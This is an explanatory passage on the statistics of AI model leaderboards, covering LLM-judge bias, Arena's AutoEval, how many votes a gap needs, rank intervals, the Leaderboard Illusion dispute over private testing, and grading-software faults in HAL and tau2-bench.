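The judge grades 89% of A's runs and 85% of B's correctly, but still ranks A and B in the wrong order. More runs only make the evaluator more confident in this error. With 100 runs each, the 2.7-point gap is well within the margin of error, but with 10,000 each it is about four standard errors. The order flips once the judge passes more than 23.6% of B's failures, less than four points above the rate at which it passes A's.

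Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, show both situations with real judges. They had five language models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine chat models, then compared the verdicts with human votes on the same comparisons. For 23 pairs of models with a clear human preference, they also checked how many verdicts a judge needed before it reliably picked the same winner as the voters.

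| Judge | Kappa with voters | Kendall's tau with voters' ranking | Pairs matched with 25 verdicts | Pairs not matched at any size tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 14 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 3 | 16 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku agreed poorly with individual votes but ranked the models almost as the voters did. They also needed fewer verdicts than people did to settle a pair. Samples of 25 human votes settled only 15 of the pairs. For Luna, samples of up to 100 verdicts didn't help on most pairs, because its errors depended on who had made the model. It scored Anthropic's models 0.245 higher than voters did, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may have contributed.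 Self-preference explains only part of such differences, since Haiku, an Anthropic model, scored Anthropic's models lower than voters did.

Tau here measures agreement with what voters liked, so a low tau doesn't prove that a judge is wrong about quality. It does mean that the choice of judge can decide the ranking. Zhu and colleagues found the same on MT-Bench, where five judges put three different models in first place, though on another benchmark four of the five ranked the models in the same order.

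Asking a second judge is a useful check, but agreement between judges doesn't prove that a result is correct. Haiku and Flash-Lite each reached one wrong conclusion, and it was the same one. All five judges also scored models from Mistral and Alibaba lower than voters did. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports a more extreme shared bias in tests of search engines. Under human labels, some reference systems, called oracles, ranked above every system built on a language model, but the language-model judges completely reversed that order.

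### AutoEval

AutoEval, the largest public attempt to rank models with an automatic judge, went live on July 30, 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). It scores a new model in under an hour, while human votes take days. Its judge is the reward model that Arena trains on its votes, which predicts votes on text 8–10% more accurately than prompted judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

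AutoEval scores a new model in four steps:

1. It samples real prompts from the live site, together with answers that other models gave.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference into a probability. If the new model's answer has a 62% chance of winning, it gets 0.62 of a vote.
4. Arena combines these fractional votes with the human votes on the other models and calculates scores by its usual method.

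The established models therefore keep their human votes, and the reward model supplies only the new model's.

Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score every model released after that. AutoEval's scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with live human scores, and most fell well inside the live scores' confidence intervals. This is a stronger test than a random split of old votes, because the training data contained none of these models' answers. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time when the true gap was more than 10 points, and every time when it was more than 15. Neither AutoEval nor live votes can separate models within five points of each other.

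Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist promising models before a full human evaluation. The results support that use, but not choosing between two leading models a few points apart.

They also don't cover long agent sessions. AutoEval works on text, vision, image generation and code, where a new model can answer an old prompt in a single response. In an agent session, each user message depends on what the agent has just done, so the old messages would soon stop making sense if replayed to a new agent. Someone would have to simulate the user. Training data would be a problem too, because Agent Arena records reactions to one agent, not choices between two. Wang, Hu and colleagues also found that reward models were much less accurate on long trajectories.

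### High correlations and close neighbours

A rank correlation of 0.98 sounds as if it leaves little room for error, but it depends heavily on how widely the models are spread. The most common version, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take 40 models that form 20 close pairs, with large gaps between the pairs. If an automatic judge gets every large gap right and reverses all 20 close pairs, each model is off by one rank. Σd² is then 40, and ρ is 1 − 240 / 63,960 ≈ 0.996. The judge would have named the wrong winner, and a buyer choosing between two neighbours in a pair would have been misled every time. For such a buyer, Arena's accuracy figures for different gaps are much more useful than the correlation.

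Researchers in machine translation found this problem before language-model judges existed. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) examined BLEU, an automatic score that compares a translation's wording with a reference. For English to German, BLEU seemed to match human ratings almost as well as newer scores did. When the researchers removed two outlying systems, which almost any score could have ranked correctly, BLEU did clearly worse than the newer scores. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same objection to tests of summary scores, because the scores get credit for ranking easy pairs of systems that researchers seldom need help comparing.

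The effect isn't always large. In *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), Kendall's tau between automatic and human rankings of 75 search systems was 0.89, and it fell only to 0.84 without the 15 weakest. But one system scored 0.81 when the language model judged relevance and 0.63 when people did, so a high overall correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate score for each system.

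### How many votes a gap needs

Even unbiased votes need large numbers to separate close competitors. On an Elo scale with the usual 400-point constant, a lead of d points means a win rate of

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If the observed win rate equals P, the number of direct votes at which a 95% interval just excludes a tie is about

n = (0.98 / (P − 0.5))²

The 0.98 is 1.96 standard errors times 0.5, the standard deviation of a vote between two nearly equal models.

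| Lead in points | Win rate | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,600 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 |
| 15 | 52.2% | 2,100 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 49 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. The table's counts are too low for reliable detection, because chance will make the observed lead smaller than the true one about half the time. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the lead needs about twice as many votes as the table lists.

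Votes against other opponents also help, but less. If a and b never meet and each plays only a third model of similar strength, comparing them with the same precision takes four times as many votes. This is one reason to choose pairs adaptively.

This many votes would be hard to collect for agents. At the 5.4 minutes per comparison in the Minecraft study, 4,600 votes would take more than 400 hours. Computer Agent Arena had only 2,201 usable votes for all 12 of its agents, which was enough to show large differences, such as the reversals from benchmark rankings, but not the order of closely ranked agents.

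### Ties and intervals on ranks

A leaderboard can show this uncertainty by giving each model a range of ranks. Arena has done so since November 2025. Next to the raw rank, which is simply the model's place by score, it prints a rank spread calculated from the confidence intervals:

- The best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval.
- The worst possible rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end.

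If three models score 1,500 ± 8, 1,492 ± 8 and 1,483 ± 7, the second model's interval overlaps the other two, but those two don't overlap each other. The rank spreads are therefore 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3. Arena counts two models as tied if their spreads overlap, so the first and third are tied at rank 2, even though the first model's whole interval is above the third's. Someone comparing two particular models should therefore look at the scores as well as the spreads.

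Checking whether score intervals overlap is also a cautious way to compare agents. Two independent scores with margins of ±8 differ significantly once they are about 11 points apart, but their intervals overlap until the gap reaches 16. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) describes how to test the differences directly. A model's best rank is 1 plus the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse. The tests need a correction for the number of comparisons. Twelve equally good agents form 66 pairs, and testing each at the 5% level without a correction would produce about three false differences.

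A tie of this kind means that the data can't establish an order. The models may still differ in quality, and more data may separate them.

Luck also tends to inflate the top score, a problem known as the winner's curse. If two agents each have a true success rate of 70% and attempt 100 tasks, the better of their two scores will be about 2.6 points too high on average, assuming that their luck is independent. The inflation grows as more agents compete. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate it by repeatedly drawing a smaller set of tasks from a benchmark and ranking the agents again. They measure how far each draw's winner scores above its own result on the full benchmark, then scale that excess down because the full benchmark has more tasks. When they ranked agents on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half, the correction reduced the average error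 in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points over 14 benchmarks.

On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries and 500 tasks, two agents shared first place at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score is inflated by 0.9 points, which is small but larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. Each leader ranked between first and sixth in at least 80% of the redrawn rankings, and 13 entries were too close to separate from the top. Tau2-bench has only 50 airline tasks. On these, five of seven models were in the leading group, and the correction lowered the top score by 3.1 points, but on the telecom tasks one model was clearly first.

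These calculations account only for chance in which tasks the benchmark includes. They assume that every recorded verdict is correct and that every entry is a representative sample of its developer's work.

### The Leaderboard Illusion dispute

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) challenged the assumption that leaderboard entries are fair. They found that Chatbot Arena let companies privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Because the scores are noisy, choosing the highest tends to overstate a model's quality, an effect known as the winner's curse.

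The paper gives inconsistent estimates of how much this could raise a score. Its summary reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, but the text reports about 50 points from 20. Both figures come from simulations. In a real test, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

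Their other complaint was that Google and OpenAI had each received, by their estimate, about a fifth of all the prompts and votes on the site. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Researchers at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, led the study, and they disclose this in the paper.

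LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores unrelated to its data. By LMArena's own analysis, testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage fades as new votes arrive. LMArena also pointed out that the two copies' confidence intervals overlapped, that any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that ArenaHard uses a language-model judge on 500 fixed prompts. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

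The operators have the better argument about how much luck can raise a score. The copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points, or a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 equally good versions would typically score two standard errors too high, so the gain would be a little over 20 points, not 100. Collecting an equal number of new votes would halve that gain. But 20 points is still enough to pass several competitors. The overlap between the copies' intervals is no defence either, because a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from this kind of chance difference.

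Fresh votes can't remove the other advantage, which comes from real differences between versions. The operators think it's good if testing helps developers find the version people like best. The programmer Simon Willison objected that their first replies skipped the main point, which is that the policy encourages companies to game the site. Llama 4 is the best example. The Decoder reports that Meta had entered a version optimized for the leaderboard, and that the ordinary version did significantly worse. The first score may have accurately measured how much voters liked the optimized version, but it was a poor guide to the ordinary one.

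Outsiders rarely know how many versions of a model a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden attempts it would take before a published lead was no longer statistically significant. Similar versions count for less because they offer fewer extra chances of a lucky score. In their scenarios, 27 related versions require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones. They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by exam-style benchmarks. Of 394 leads over the next model down, 391 were not significant even assuming no hidden attempts, so the main problem on that leaderboard was ordinary noise. One of the other three would no longer be significant if the developer had tried three versions. Agent benchmarks are open to the same kind of selection, since a developer can run a public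 benchmark privately as often as the budget allows.

### Removing a few votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes they could delete to change which model ranks first. Trying every combination is impossible, so their program estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, deletes the votes that matter most and fits the Bradley–Terry model again. They report only reversals that the refit confirms, but the search may miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the leader.

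| Leaderboard | Who judged | Votes removed to change the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 |

Two votes can matter so much because an upset affects a model's score far more than an expected win does. If the fit gives a strong model a 95% chance of beating a weak one, a single loss cancels out 19 wins against that opponent. Both decisive votes in Chatbot Arena were upsets. The second-placed version of GPT-4 had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and removing those losses moved it into first place.

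This is a worst case, because a program searched for the most damaging votes. Removing two votes at random would almost never have changed the ranking. The result mostly shows that two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied. Rank intervals are meant to show such ties, but they were fragile too. In some arenas the intervals left a single model in first place, and removing a small share of the votes ended its sole lead.

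MT-Bench's rankings were more robust, probably because it has only six models, carefully written questions and expert annotators. Neither human nor automatic votes were consistently more fragile. The method may be most useful for identifying which votes an evaluator should read. Deleting those votes because they look odd would be unwise, since someone who already favours one model can find a reason to call almost any unexpected result a mistake.

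### Faults in the grading software

A fault in the grading software can make a ranking wrong even when the votes and tasks are sound. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited two carefully maintained leaderboards, Princeton's HAL and tau2-bench, from their published records, without running any agents.

HAL tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds. Tool-Calling was written for the benchmark, and Generalist was meant for any task. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower because of how it ended conversations, not because it was general. τ-bench grades a run only when the agent calls a closing tool or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. Generalist often sent a last message and stopped, so the grader never started and the system recorded the run as a failure. τ-bench graded 98% of Tool-Calling's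 runs and 51% of Generalist's.

Liu replayed the ungraded runs through the benchmark's own rules. Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap between the scaffolds disappeared. Among 27 archived runs of the benchmark, 48 of the 351 pairwise orderings reversed. Most of Generalist's gain comes from tasks that require no change to the database, which an agent passes if it leaves the database alone. On tasks that required a change, the rate rose only from 28% to 33%, but the added successes were real and HAL had recorded them as failures.

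This is the same reversal in the rankings described at the beginning of the section, but with the error in the other direction. The grader rejected good runs by one scaffold far more often than good runs by the other, and no confidence interval would have shown this difference.

Liu found two more faults in HAL. In 70 of 134 runs, the cost column counted some model calls twice, so it listed one run that cost $74.99 at $149.98. Average prices taken from HAL may therefore be too high. The archived trajectories also contained the grader's actions. The grader carries out the reference solution to work out the correct final state, and the software had added those steps to the agent's record in 68% of 2,334 cases. In 58 of these, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the complete correct sequence, so a judge reading it would have good reason to pass the run.

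Corrections can also reorder a leaderboard. When tau2-bench fixed its grading of banking tasks, Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Liu regraded 800 old runs after an update to the airline tasks, and 77 verdicts changed. On the telecom tasks, the regrading program misread four files and rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program printed them without a warning. Anyone comparing an old score with a new one needs to know that the same version of the grader produced both.

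HAL's maintainers confirmed all three faults within five weeks and added warnings to the site, but by early November they had not changed the published numbers. Liu's proposed checks take little work. A leaderboard can list the grader version behind each score, record whether the agent or the grader took each action, and show the share of runs that the grader scored. Generalist's 30% would have looked suspicious at once next to that share.
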